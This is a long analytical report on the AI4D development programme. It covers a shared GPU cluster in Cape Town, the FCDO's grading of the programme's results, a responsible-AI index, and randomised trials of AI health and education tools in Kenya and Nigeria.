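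A rack of eight B300 servers can draw up to 109 kilowatts, according to Goldstuck, or 13.6 kilowatts per eight-GPU server. At that level, one server would use 119 MWh a year. If a server instead averages 70% of its maximum and cooling adds 30%, it uses about 109 MWh a year. The panels would therefore generate enough for two servers, or about a third of what a six-server cluster needs, without counting storage.

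The panels would help, but the cluster would still add to the university's emissions. Six servers would use about 650 MWh a year, which would produce roughly 570 tonnes of carbon dioxide at the rate implied by the university's figures. The panels would offset 200 tonnes of that.

The panels also do little for reliability. They could produce more than the cluster needs at midday, with the surplus going to other buildings, but they produce nothing at night. South Africa has a history of scheduled power cuts, so the cluster will need batteries or generators to keep long jobs running through an evening outage.

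### Four ways to share a week

If the cluster is as useful as its backers hope, researchers will ask for more time than it has. Georgina Rakotonirainy, a statistician at the university, told the workshop that fairness "must be defined", and described four kinds that can conflict. Each can be turned into a rule:

- **Proportional fairness** gives every user an equal share of the resource.
- **Temporal fairness** makes everyone wait equally long.
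- **Institutional fairness** gives every institution equal access.
- **Social fairness** makes extra room for underrepresented groups.

Suppose three universities share the 48 GPUs for a week and together ask for 14,000 GPU-hours. At 70% use, the cluster can provide about 5,600.

| | Users | Underrepresented users | GPU-hours requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large research university | 40 | 5 | 8,500 |
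| Teaching university | 50 | 25 | 3,500 |
| Small rural university | 10 | 10 | 2,000 |

Under the proportional rule, each of the 100 users gets 56 hours. Under the temporal rule, each university gets 40% of what it asked for, assuming that requests arrive steadily and the cluster takes them in order. The institutional rule divides the week into three. The social rule is assumed to count each underrepresented user twice.

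| GPU-hours received | Large research university | Teaching university | Small rural university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 2,240 | 2,800 | 560 |
| Temporal | 3,400 | 1,400 | 800 |
| Institutional | 1,867 | 1,867 | 1,867 |
| Social | 1,800 | 3,000 | 800 |

Each university would prefer a different rule, even if none of them were greedy. The large university does best when everyone waits equally, because it asks for the most. The small one does more than three times as well under the institutional rule as under the proportional one. The teaching university would choose the social rule, because half of its many users count twice.

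Some rules are also easy to exploit. If the large university doubled its request to 17,000 hours, the temporal rule would give it about 4,230 hours and cut the small university to about 500. At the ACI, a simple queue would also put someone who gets online only in the evening behind everyone who applied that morning, which would undo part of the benefit of letting people work offline.

The institutional rule gives each researcher at the small university 187 hours and each one at the large university 47, which is hard to defend if the large university's project is the one on malaria. None of the four rules depends on the quality of the research.

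A mixture of allocation rules would probably work best. The ACI could guarantee each institution a minimum, divide most of the rest by number of users, keep a reserve for large projects approved by a panel, and give unused time to whoever is next in the queue. Annette Hübschle, who leads the project's social research, is due to develop tools for fair allocation. The ACI should publish its rule before the cluster opens, because once universities have seen the queue, each will prefer the rule that benefits it most.

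### Can a cluster this size work "at the frontier of AI"?

Jonathan Shock, who leads the ACI, said it would let researchers and students across Africa "work at the frontier of AI". The university went further in its announcement and spoke of turning them into "creators of frontier AI". If that means training models that compete with the best, the claim is far from true.

A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six calculations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token of text. If each GPU performs 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, all 48 could train a model with 8 billion parameters on about 2.6 trillion tokens in a month. This would be a respectable small model, but training it would leave no GPUs for the other 299 users that month.

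A company that trains on 100,000 similar GPUs for three months does work that would take this cluster more than 500 years. The gap is growing. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that the computing used to train notable models has doubled about every five months. If that rate continues, the computing used will grow roughly 150-fold during the ACI's three years. Universities in rich countries can't keep up either. The same paper notes that industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI found none from academia.

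But much useful work needs far less computing power. Training an existing 8-billion-parameter model once on the University of Pretoria team's 18.6 billion tokens of text in African languages would take about 250 GPU-hours, a quarter of one user's yearly share. At this scale, the limit is the amount of text available, which more GPUs would not increase. One user's share would also easily cover adapting a speech model to a few hundred hours of recordings.

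The cluster could also run models too large for it to train. A server with eight B300 GPUs has about 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold an open model with a trillion parameters at one byte each. Researchers could test such a model in Hausa or study why it fails, and publish results that matter to frontier AI companies.

A fairer comparison is with other academics. In a 2024 survey, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. An ACI user who could sometimes book a whole eight-GPU server would have more than that. But the cluster has 48 GPUs for 300 people, or about one for every six, so such bookings would have to be short.

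### The AI Hub's faster, temporary alternative

Through their AI Hub for Sustainable Development, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and Italy offered 120 projects, mostly start-ups, mentoring and credits for free time on computers owned by others. UNDP's *AI Hub Compute Accelerator Programme Application* (2025) set aside 20 places for ventures ready to use the computing immediately and 100 for those at an earlier stage.

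UNDP advertised the programme in September 2025. By February 2026, the Hub had distributed 1.5 million GPU-hours from Amazon, Microsoft and the Italian computing centre Cineca, according to The Standard's *Kenya, Italy hand 130 African startups keys to AI revolution* (2026). A 48-GPU cluster in Cape Town would need about five years to supply that many GPU-hours.

Tsado and Lee say that earlier American compute credit schemes failed to choose people who would use the credits, and that good researchers ran out within months. The Hub's programme was due to last only six months. It covered 14 countries, but not South Africa or Nigeria, according to Shega's *AI Hub Compute Accelerator Programme opens for African AI innovators*. The ACI will be slower and smaller, but it could still be serving students in 2030 and have technicians who know how to build the next cluster.

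Researchers may soon have other options. Cassava has put seed money into AISCA, which ITWeb Africa's *AISCA launches to close Africa's AI compute gap* describes as a foundation in Kigali offering computing and training. Finland has offered to help South Africans use its Lumi supercomputer, according to van Rooyen (2026) in *A Finnish supercomputer could help close South Africa's AI computing gap*. Nigeria has proposed that African countries pool their machines for work that none could manage alone, according to Whitehead (2026) in *Nigeria Proposes Pooling Africa's Compute for Large-Scale AI Work*. The ACI's shared login could be a practical start on pooling, since universities must recognise each other's users before they can share GPUs.

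## How the programme measures its own results

The FCDO grades its aid programmes once a year, and it gave AI4D an A+ for the programme's first year. The grade is based on how what grantees produced compared with that year's targets. It doesn't measure whether anyone's life improved, and it covers a period that ended almost a year before the New Delhi summit.

The first annual review, dated 15 April 2025, appears to be the latest public account of AI4D's results. The second was due around April 2026. But when ICTworks, a website about technology in development, discussed the ministry's March 2026 budget allocations, it still gave A+ as the score in the "most recent published annual review", and its budget figures match those in the 2025 review.

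### How the FCDO gets from spending to a grade

The FCDO starts with a theory of change, which explains how its spending should lead to the result it wants. AI4D funded a university laboratory in Ghana that produced labelled pictures of diseased crops. This dataset is an output, something the programme produces directly. If a developer used the pictures in an app and farmers adopted it, that would be an outcome, a change in what people outside the programme do. Impact is the long-term aim, which for AI4D is an "inclusive responsible AI ecosystem" that improves everyone's quality of life.

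Each step depends on assumptions the FCDO makes, including that AI can solve persistent social and economic problems and that local leadership makes projects more effective. If an assumption is wrong, grantees can meet every output target without achieving the outcome.

AI4D has six outputs and two outcomes. The outcomes are that governments enact responsible AI policies and that useful AI tools reach many people. For each output, the FCDO chooses indicators, which are things it can count, and sets yearly milestones for most of them. It then grades the output on a five-point scale:

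- A++ if results substantially exceeded expectations
- A+ if they moderately exceeded them
- A if they met them
- B if they fell moderately short
- C if they fell substantially short

Each output also has a weight, and the weighted grades produce the overall score. The outcomes don't count towards it.

### Where the A+ comes from

| Output | Weight | Grade | Indicators with a milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
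| Getting research to policymakers | 23% | A++ | 6 of 6 |
| Research on AI governance and its effects | 23% | A+ | 1 of 3 |
| Datasets | 13% | A+ | 2 of 4 |
| Labs, networks and students | 23% | A+ | 3 of 3 |
| New AI tools | 18% | A+ | 1 of 5 |
| Spreading proven tools | 0% | Not scored | 0 of 2 |

The FCDO doesn't show its arithmetic, but the score is easy to reconstruct. With five points for an A++, four for an A+ and so on down to one for a C, the total is:

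0.23 × 5 + 0.77 × 4 = 4.23

The nearest grade is A+. Any evenly spaced set of points gives the same grade, because outputs graded A+ carry 77% of the weight.

Two of those outputs are graded on little evidence. The research grade depends only on how many working and conference papers grantees published, and the grade for new tools depends only on how many of the tools were for health. Together, the two grades make up 41% of the overall score.

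Ten of the 23 output indicators had no milestone, so they could not lower the grade. They include research quality, which IDRC plans to assess with its own method, and the number of datasets about gender or disability. AI4D recorded no datasets of either kind in its first year. Peer-reviewed papers take a long time to publish, so it was reasonable not to set a target for them so early. But the programme describes inclusion as one of its main principles, and its score would have been the same if nobody had planned any work on those datasets.

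The main results were as follows.

| Indicator | Milestone | Result | Above milestone | FCDO's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instances of policymakers taking part in research | 20 | 66 | 230% | Substantially exceeded |
| Policies "informed" by AI4D evidence | 11 | 11 | 0% | Met |
| Working and conference papers | 10 | 19 | 90% | Substantially exceeded |
| New or updated datasets | 3 | 6 | 100% | Moderately exceeded |
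| Dataset downloads | 400 | 513 | 28% | Moderately exceeded |
| Labs and networks | 25 | 28 | 12% | Moderately exceeded |
| Health innovations | 47 | 57 | 21% | Substantially exceeded |

The FCDO's descriptions are inconsistent. It rates producing twice as many datasets as planned as a moderate success, but beating the target for health innovations by 21% as a substantial one. It may have reasoned that three extra datasets are not many, but it doesn't explain how it distinguishes moderate from substantial success.

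This inconsistency didn't inflate the overall score. Research and new tools each had only one indicator with a milestone, and both indicators "substantially exceeded" their milestones, yet each output got an A+ instead of an A++. If the FCDO had followed its own descriptions, outputs with 64% of the weight would have got an A++ and the total would have been 4.64, closer to an A++ than an A+. Perhaps the reviewers thought one indicator was too little evidence for the top grade, which would have been sensible.

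### Results that match their targets exactly

Five results exactly match their milestones: 11 policies informed, 22 meetings or other engagements with senior policymakers, 85 people trained in gender and disability inclusion, 1,100 beneficiaries and £950,000 of extra funding for AI4D-supported tools. The last two are outcome measures. The FCDO says it set no milestones for outcomes in the first year and only established baselines for later comparison, yet the same review gives a milestone for each.

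Officials most likely entered the first year's result as that year's milestone. Using the result as a baseline would be harmless, but a programme can't miss a milestone set after the result. Something similar may have happened with the 11 policies, because the FCDO moved that indicator from the outcomes to the outputs during the year. The results framework, which lists every indicator and target, might show when each milestone was set, but in April 2025 it was still "awaiting publication".

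Other milestones were probably too low. Grantees held 27 events against a target of 10, and governments and others sought African institutions' expertise 67 times against a target of 20. The FCDO recommends recalibrating the milestones "to be more realistic", and gives the 19 papers as an example. If it has done so, the next grade could be lower even if grantees did more. The results are therefore a better basis for comparing the two reviews than the letter grades.

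### What the indicators count

Most indicators measure activity. The figure of 66 is the number of "instances" of participation, so an official who attended three research workshops could be counted three times. All 513 downloads were of datasets from the laboratory at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana, and a download doesn't show that anyone used the data.

The 28 labs and networks are hard to identify. The FCDO lists 12 labs (including the two that had not opened), three networks on particular subjects and what it counts as seven health networks, which makes 22. Adding the three policy hubs gives 25, leaving three unexplained.

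The A++ for getting research to policymakers looks weaker when the indicators that measure activity are left out. Grantees beat their targets for events, publications, participation and requests for expertise, but only met their targets for contact with senior policymakers and policies informed, the two indicators closest to real influence.

A policy that AI4D informs can also be withdrawn. The FCDO named South Africa's national AI strategy among those that grantees had helped draft, although it doesn't list the 11 policies it counts. In August 2026, McLeod (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy collapse shows up in World Bank report*, wrote that the country was missing from the World Bank's list of economies with a national AI strategy. Whitehead (2026), in *South Africa Left Off World Bank's Global AI Strategy Map*, attributes this to the policy's withdrawal in April. The scoring method doesn't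 require the FCDO to subtract withdrawn policies from its count. The FCDO should report how many of the policies are in force as well as how many AI4D informed.

The FCDO's programme lead and programme manager led the review, and their team's portfolio lead checked it, so the grade is an assessment by people responsible for the programme. This is normal for a management tool, and they probably know the projects better than an outsider would. For independent evidence, the FCDO has a separate evaluation strategy for 2026 to 2030. IDRC hired a consultancy, Genesis Analytics, to evaluate AI4D's first phase. The UK's aid watchdog, ICAI, could also examine the programme, though its own programme budget is 40% lower from April 2026, according to its *Annual report 2025-26* (2026).

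The text of the review describes problems that the grade does not show. The FCDO reports that AI4D supported no students with disabilities in its first year, and that few women with disabilities responded to a scholarship call meant to help fix this. The organisers therefore assessed candidates with disabilities and women candidates together. This should fill the places, but it could also hide whether any go to women with disabilities.

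### Spending per beneficiary

The FCDO's first-year spending works out at £5,869 for each of the 1,100 beneficiaries, or £6,823 with IDRC's money included. These figures are very weak evidence about value for money, even though they look very bad for a programme whose beneficiaries were mostly chatbot users.

The 1,100 people used tools that came out of an African health network in AI4D's first phase, before the UK joined, while most of the first year's money went into starting or extending projects that will have users later, if at all. Much of AI4D also has no direct users to count. For example, a PhD student in Ghana or an adviser to the Senegalese government may do a lot of good without "reaching" anyone as the FCDO defines it.

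That sense is also very broad. One of the tools is BESHTE, a chatbot from the University of Embu in Kenya that encourages young people to get tested for HIV. It works in English, Swahili and Sheng, a local slang. The FCDO reports that 500 young people used it. If the 1,100 includes them, this one chatbot accounts for almost half the total. The review has no figure for how many of its users got tested.

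The cost per person could later mislead in the opposite direction. AI4D plans to help Jacaranda Health, a non-profit whose PROMPTS service uses AI to sort patients' messages, expand to new countries. If PROMPTS brought in five million people by 2029 and AI4D counted them all, the full £63.6 million would come to less than £13 each, even if every other project had failed. It would be more useful to divide the cost of a single tool by the number of people who use it, and to report the result alongside evidence that the tool helped them, ideally from a randomised trial.

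### What the Global Index on Responsible AI scores

AI4D measures its other outcome, better AI policy, by counting the countries in Africa and Asia that improve their score on the Global Index on Responsible AI. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, produces the Index and released the first edition in June 2024. The second edition came out on schedule. The Center released it in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, according to Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*.

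The second edition gives 135 countries a score out of 100. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* explains that the Center based its indicators on international commitments such as UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. The Center hired a local expert in each country to collect evidence on government policy and whether officials carry it out, the work of civil society, and what it calls enabling conditions. The subjects range from children's rights to AI's environmental effects.

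One indicator is whether a government must disclose the algorithms it uses. Only 18% of countries require this. Norway has the highest score, 74.66, and the world average is about 35. Africa's average is 22, the lowest of any region.

The new edition also distinguishes policies that have been implemented from those that exist only on paper. The researchers found evidence of implementation for 55% of active policies and laws worldwide and 45% of those in the global South. For AI4D, this is an improvement on counting policies informed by the programme, because a government gets less credit for publishing a strategy it doesn't implement.

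### AI4D pays for its own yardstick

IDRC started the Index with Canada's foreign ministry, and AI4D absorbed it in 2023. IDRC and the FCDO funded the second edition through AI4D. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) lists two more major projects with the same funders, the African Observatory on Responsible AI and the safety hub at the University of Cape Town. The Center therefore depends on AI4D for much of its work, and its Index will be one of the measures of whether AI4D has succeeded.

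The same overlap exists in Asia, where two of the four organisations leading the Asia AI4D Observatory, the East-West Management Institute and LIRNEasia, are also partners in making the Index, according to EWMI's *Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI)*. They could advise a government on its AI policy and then help produce that policy's score. The FCDO also listed the release of the Index's first edition as a milestone AI4D had met, so the Index is both a product of the programme and a measure of its success.

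Part of each country's Index score reflects the work of civil society, and AI4D funds civil society groups to work on responsible AI. In principle, their work could raise a country's score even if its government changed nothing.

None of this shows that anyone has distorted the results. The findings are not flattering to a programme that has worked on African AI policy since 2020. In its summary of the first edition, the Global Center on AI Governance (2024) concluded that "AI governance does not translate into responsible AI", which nearly contradicts one of AI4D's assumptions.

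The alternative indexes are also less suited to measuring AI4D's results. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) compares the main ones. Oxford Insights' index measures how ready governments are to use AI in public services, the International Monetary Fund's measures how prepared countries are to adopt AI, and Tortoise Media's ranks countries on investment and innovation. A country could do well on all three while using AI to spy on its citizens. Only the Global Index measures responsible AI in roughly AI4D's sense, and it uses local researchers in the countries AI4D focuses on. If AI4D withdrew its money to make the Index more independent, there might be no third edition.

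AI4D has good reason to use the Index, but it should stop treating the number of countries whose scores improve as evidence of its own effect.

### Why more countries will probably "improve" anyway

Almost every country is writing AI policies. In the global South, national policies covered 4.7 of the Index's topics on average in the second edition, up from 2.5 in the first. Many countries would have made progress without AI4D, and a country that gained a tenth of a point would count the same as one that gained 20. This made a positive result likely, and the FCDO said in April 2025, before the researchers had collected the new evidence, that it expected to report one in its 2026/27 review.

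It is also unclear whether the two sets of scores are comparable. *The Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024) gives three dimensions for the first edition, while the second has five. The Center says it updated the measurement framework between editions, and its July release compares them by topics covered rather than by score.

The rankings have changed a lot. In 2024, AI4D's news page linked to headlines reporting that South Africa was first in Africa and that Nigeria trailed Benin and Senegal. Now Nigeria is first, and South Africa is not among the six African countries above the world average. The new method might explain part of the change. South Africa's withdrawal of its policy can't explain it, because that happened after the evidence for the new edition ends in September 2025.

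The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had the same problem when it changed the method for an index of the rule of law. Argentina's score stayed almost the same, but the country moved up by about 26 percentile points. The Chamber's *Global Rule of Law and Business Dashboard 2026* (2026) describes scores from the two methods as "not directly comparable" and recalculates the old results with the new method so that readers can see the real trend. The Global Center could do the same for the indicators that appear in both editions. Without this, the FCDO can't say how many countries improved.

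Even a genuine improvement has many possible causes. Nigeria rose 42 places in the Index to 38th, with a score of 45.93, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Ranks First in Africa, 38th Globally in Responsible AI Index* (2026), and its minister credited the country's own deliberate efforts. According to Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress*, the Index's researchers praised a 2023 data protection law, a national technology training scheme and the 2025 AI strategy. AI4D's grantees contributed to the strategy, but the law predates AI4D's second phase.

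The African results do not clearly show that AI4D improves a country's score. Grantees have helped to write or carry out national strategies in four of the six African countries above the world average (Nigeria, Kenya, Ghana and Benin), but they did similar work in Senegal, Uganda and South Africa, which are not among the six. AI4D also tends to work where governments are already interested in AI policy and universities are strong, and those countries would probably score well without it.

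A fairer test would compare score changes in countries where AI4D is active with those in similar countries where it isn't, using the same method for both years and leaving out the civil society part. The FCDO could check the result against another index. Lawyers Hub's *Bridging the Gap* announces an index of AI governance in all 54 African states, while the Global Index covers 39. The comparison wouldn't prove that AI4D caused the difference, but it would be much better evidence than a count.

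The new edition is useful only as a baseline for the Asia AI4D Observatory, because its evidence ends five months before the launch. If the Center keeps to a two-year cycle, the next edition will appear in mid-2028, with evidence up to about the end of 2027 at the latest. It would miss the Observatory's last year, when any influence on policy is most likely to show.

### What to check, and when

The annual grade won't reveal much about the three initiatives either. None of the output indicators in the April 2025 framework measures computing power, so a working cluster in Cape Town would affect the score only through the students and projects that used it. Language data counts only towards the datasets output, which has the smallest weight of those scored, and a dataset with five hours of speech counts the same as one with 500. The FCDO and IDRC may have changed the framework since then. Until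 they publish any new version, the following checks would be more informative.

| Initiative | What to look for | Where | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia AI4D Observatory | At least one framework for evaluating AI systems, and finished studies of the six conditions | LIRNEasia's website, or the Observatory's own when it opens | February 2027 |
| Asia AI4D Observatory | A specific recommendation that a government has adopted and put into force | The Observatory's dated publications and the government's official records | February 2029 |
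| Languages Hub | A list of the 40 languages, and downloadable data from the January 2026 call | The Hub's website and public data libraries | April 2027 |
| Languages Hub | For each language, hours of checked speech, a score on an open test and the number of people using a tool | The same places, and independent tests such as *PazaBench* | March 2029 |
| Cape Town cluster | Researchers outside the university running jobs on the GPUs | The University of Cape Town's announcements | March 2027 |
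| Cape Town cluster | 300 active users at five or more institutions, and the share of GPU time that goes to outsiders | A usage report, which the university would have to publish | March 2029 |

Some of these dates come from the projects' own plans. The April 2027 date for the Languages Hub is only suggested, and gives the winners of the January call about a year to produce something. The March 2029 dates match the end of AI4D. A delay of a few months would matter less than failing to report it.

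The best source on the programme as a whole is DevTracker, the FCDO's website for aid projects, where the 2026 review and the results framework should appear. Spending data should be more up to date, because the FCDO now publishes it monthly, one month in arrears, according to the UK government's *UK NAP6 final status update commitment 2*. DevTracker is under review, so the documents may move. AI4D's news page is a poor substitute, because it has only three items from 2025, although the FCDO promised continuous updates to the programme's website.

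## What trials show about AI tools in poorer countries

AI4D is based on the idea that better access to AI improves people's lives. Researchers can test this one tool at a time, and some of the best evidence so far comes from health care in Kenya. In one trial there, an AI tool gave clinicians mostly sound advice for about four US cents a patient. In another, a text-message service led more new mothers to go for check-ups. Neither trial showed that patients or mothers became healthier.

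### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs a comparison group, an outcome that matters to people, and a measure of cost. PROMPTS, a text-message service from the Kenyan non-profit Jacaranda Health, shows why the comparison group matters. Jacaranda reports that 95% of mothers on PROMPTS gave birth with a skilled attendant, compared with 66% nationally (GSMA, *AI for Impact at Scale*, 2026). But women usually join PROMPTS at antenatal clinics, and women who go to them are more likely to give birth in a hospital anyway. *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared clinics that offered PROMPTS with clinics that didn't, and found that 99% of women in the first group and 98% in the second gave birth in a health facility.

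The choice of outcome matters just as much, because people may not use an accurate model, or may use it every day without benefiting. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda et al., 2026) compared AI models' answers with those of local clinicians in Rwanda. Google's Gemini-2 averaged 4.49 out of 5, 0.83 points more than local general practitioners, and the models' answers cost less than a 500th as much. The models did slightly worse in Kinyarwanda but still outscored the clinicians. This is strong evidence of accuracy, but it doesn't show whether nurses in Rwanda would follow the advice or whether their patients would recover.

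### Two studies of one tool at Penda Health

Penda Health runs private clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Its AI Consult tool uses an OpenAI model to check the officer's notes during the visit and warn of possible mistakes. In early versions, the officer had to ask for a check. *How Penda Health Leverages AI to Enhance Clinical Safety* (Thitu, 2025) reports that the suggestions were accurate, but few officers asked for them because it interrupted their work. Penda then made the checks automatic.

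Penda and OpenAI studied the new version over about 40,000 visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025) reports that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study measured errors in care, not whether patients recovered.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial of the tool's effect on patients. The trial randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to have the tool and 51 to work without it. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

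After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the result pointed the other way, to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool. The adjustment matters because the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. The plausible range for the adjusted result ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so the trial could not rule out that the tool made no difference.

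This null result is compatible with the earlier drop in errors. Most people who go to a clinic with a cough or fever get better even if the clinician makes a mistake, so there were few failures to prevent. Some benefits would also take more than 14 days to appear. One clinical officer credits the tool with helping her catch a baby's heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," she says in a report by Michigan Public (2026). Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients.

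The trial also showed that officers often didn't follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and ignored it in 232. The experts judged the officer's choice unjustified in 716 cases. A more accurate model would not have helped much in those cases, because the advice was usually sound already.

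The model cost $0.04 per patient. If the tool really prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, the model would cost $8 per failure prevented, excluding software, training and supervision. Officers with the tool also spent about $0.15 less per patient on antibiotics, though the researchers decided to look at this only after the trial. Agweyu and colleagues warn that Penda's clinics are urban and already audit their own care. A poorly supervised rural clinic might have more errors to prevent but might also lack the computers and electronic records the tool needs.

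### Tutoring in Nigeria and business advice in Kenya

The results in education look better. The World Bank's *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) tested six weeks of after-school English lessons in which Nigerian secondary pupils used Microsoft Copilot with a teacher present. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The programme cost about $48 a pupil. But the comparison group got no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from more time with a teacher. A trial that gave both groups the same lessons, one with AI and one without, would show how much the AI added.

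Otis and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave some of 640 Kenyan business owners an AI business adviser on WhatsApp and the rest a standard business guide. After five months, the adviser had no average effect on revenue or profit. Owners who were doing well at the start gained, while those who were struggling did worse than their counterparts with the guide, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems. This should concern anyone running a programme meant to reduce inequality, because the average hid losses among the people they most want to help.

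### How PROMPTS sorts messages

PROMPTS is the only tool the FCDO counted as successfully scaled in AI4D's first year. A woman usually signs up at her first antenatal visit. She gets free text messages suited to her stage of pregnancy, along with appointment reminders, and can text back questions. The service works on basic phones.

Jacaranda began sorting these questions automatically in 2019, with software that looked for keywords such as "bleeding". In 2023 it added a language model, UlizaLlama, which it had adapted from Meta's Llama using more than a million past questions and answers. GSMA describes the current process:

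1. The system works out what the message is about and how urgent it is. A question about eating avocados is low priority, while a headache that has lasted for hours is urgent.
2. Urgent messages go straight to a clinical help desk, which is open day and night and replies by text or phone.
3. UlizaLlama drafts answers to the rest, and a second model checks each draft for clarity and medical accuracy.
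4. If the second model has low confidence in a draft, the question goes to the help desk too.

By early 2025 PROMPTS was getting about 12,000 questions a day and answering 70% of them automatically, leaving about 3,600 for people to answer. A separate model estimates a woman's risk from her past messages and her answers to health questions. According to IDRC, which supports the work, Jacaranda is also studying whether income, literacy and location can help identify women at higher risk.

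### What the PROMPTS trial measured

Vatsa and colleagues recruited 6,139 pregnant women at 40 health facilities in late 2021 and interviewed them by phone until August 2022. Half the facilities offered PROMPTS. The table shows some of the results. Its last column uses estimates adjusted for differences between the women and facilities.

| Outcome | Without PROMPTS | With PROMPTS | Clear effect? |
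|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about danger signs in pregnancy answered correctly | 67% | 71% | Yes |
| At least four antenatal visits | 78% | 82% | Uncertain |
| At least two postnatal visits | 41% | 48% | Yes |
| Sought care for a danger sign in pregnancy | 54% | 56% | No |
| Sought care for a danger sign in the newborn | 22% | 23% | No |
| Always put the baby to sleep on its back | 3% | 5% | Yes |

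The researchers grouped the outcomes into six areas and found small gains in five, of 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations. A gain of 0.08 would move an average woman from the 50th to the 53rd percentile. They found no such gain in seeking care for danger signs, the area most likely to save lives. The rise in postnatal visits is the most useful result, although it isn't statistically significant without the adjustment.

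PROMPTS is also very cheap, and Jacaranda puts its cost at 74 cents per woman for her whole time on the service. If a clinic invites 100 women and 85 join, the total is about $63. The trial suggests that about seven more of the 100 would then get the recommended postnatal visits, at a cost of roughly $8.50 per additional woman, excluding the visits. A health ministry could reasonably pay for this even with some doubt about the size of the effect.

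AI4D's *PROMPTS* makes much bigger claims, crediting the service with "a 20% increase in prenatal checkup attendance" and saying it is already saving lives. In the trial, women averaged 4.73 antenatal visits at clinics with PROMPTS and 4.65 at clinics without it, a difference of less than 2% that could easily be chance. The 20% probably refers to postnatal care, since Mulago Foundation's *Jacaranda Health* gives the same figure for the recommended postnatal visits. The trial was too small to detect an effect on deaths or illness, and all its outcomes were based on what women told interviewers.

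### What nobody knows about PROMPTS

The trial ended before Jacaranda introduced its language model, so it provides little evidence about the AI that mothers use now. It also tested the whole service, including reminders that need no AI. The AI may have added a lot by making it affordable to answer thousands of questions, but measuring how much would require a trial comparing the service with and without AI.

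The most worrying gap in the evidence is how many urgent messages the system wrongly marks as routine. AI4D says 90% of high-risk cases now reach hospital care, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many such cases the system misses. Jacaranda could estimate this cheaply by asking nurses to read 1,000 randomly chosen messages that the system had marked as routine, and publishing how many they would have treated as urgent.

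Expansion makes this check more important. AI4D's *Getting to scale* describes a project to study how PROMPTS grew in Kenya and how Jacaranda is adapting it for Tanzania and Ghana, where Jacaranda expects to reach another two million women. It lists plans for case studies, policy briefs and roadmaps, but does not mention a new trial of mothers' health. Twi, which many Ghanaian mothers speak, is also new to Jacaranda's system, so the system may miss emergencies described in Twi even if it performs well in Swahili.

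### The AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact

AI4D has started paying for more trials through the AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact, which J-PAL and IDinsight run. J-PAL is a research network based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that specialises in randomised trials, and IDinsight is a non-profit that advises on evidence. J-PAL (2025) puts the Alliance's budget at £2.75 million, within a wider $7.5 million collaboration with Google.org. The FCDO is contributing £1 million, less than 2% of the £53 million it has committed to AI4D.

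The studies themselves appear under another name, Project AI Evidence, which J-PAL runs with money from the Alliance's funders and others. MIT News' *New J-PAL research and policy initiative to test and scale AI innovations* reports that its first round funded eight studies and describes work on these tools:

- In Kenya, a tool from the company EIDU helps teachers spot gaps in pupils' learning and adapt their lessons.
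- In India, the non-profit Pratham is developing a tool to support its method of teaching children at their current level.
- Also in Kenya, career counsellors will use AI to identify skills that job seekers have overlooked.
- In Italy, researchers will test whether two tools can reduce teachers' gender bias.

J-PAL and MIT have not said which funder is paying for which study or when results are due. Of the two Kenyan health trials, the Penda trial took just over 13 months from the first patient to acceptance by a journal, and the PROMPTS trial took more than three years from recruitment to publication. If the funded studies take about as long as these trials, the first results could arrive in 2027 and the last might come after AI4D ends in March 2029. J-PAL opened a second funding round in December 2025, according to its *Project AI Evidence* (2025), and the studies it funds will probably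 finish even later.

None of the studies that MIT describes tests the Observatory, the Languages Hub or the Cape Town cluster. The studies could still help AI4D decide which tools to expand, provided J-PAL publishes disappointing results as prominently as good ones. This is especially important because Google.org, one of the main funders, is the charitable arm of a company that sells AI.

### Do models change too fast for trials?

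The Penda trial used GPT-4o. By the time a journal accepted the results, OpenAI had released much stronger models, and OpenAI reports that scores on its own health test had already doubled between GPT-4o and o3. A health ministry reading the trial today can't buy quite the same tool and would want a newer one. On this view, trials carefully test products that no longer matter.

Agweyu and colleagues accept part of the objection and call their results a "temporal benchmark", a record of what one model did at one time. The null result doesn't prove that today's models can't help patients. But the trial also measured how clinicians respond to warnings when they are busy, which changes much more slowly than the models. Barriers to care also change slowly, such as when a pregnant woman knows she should go to hospital but can't pay for transport.

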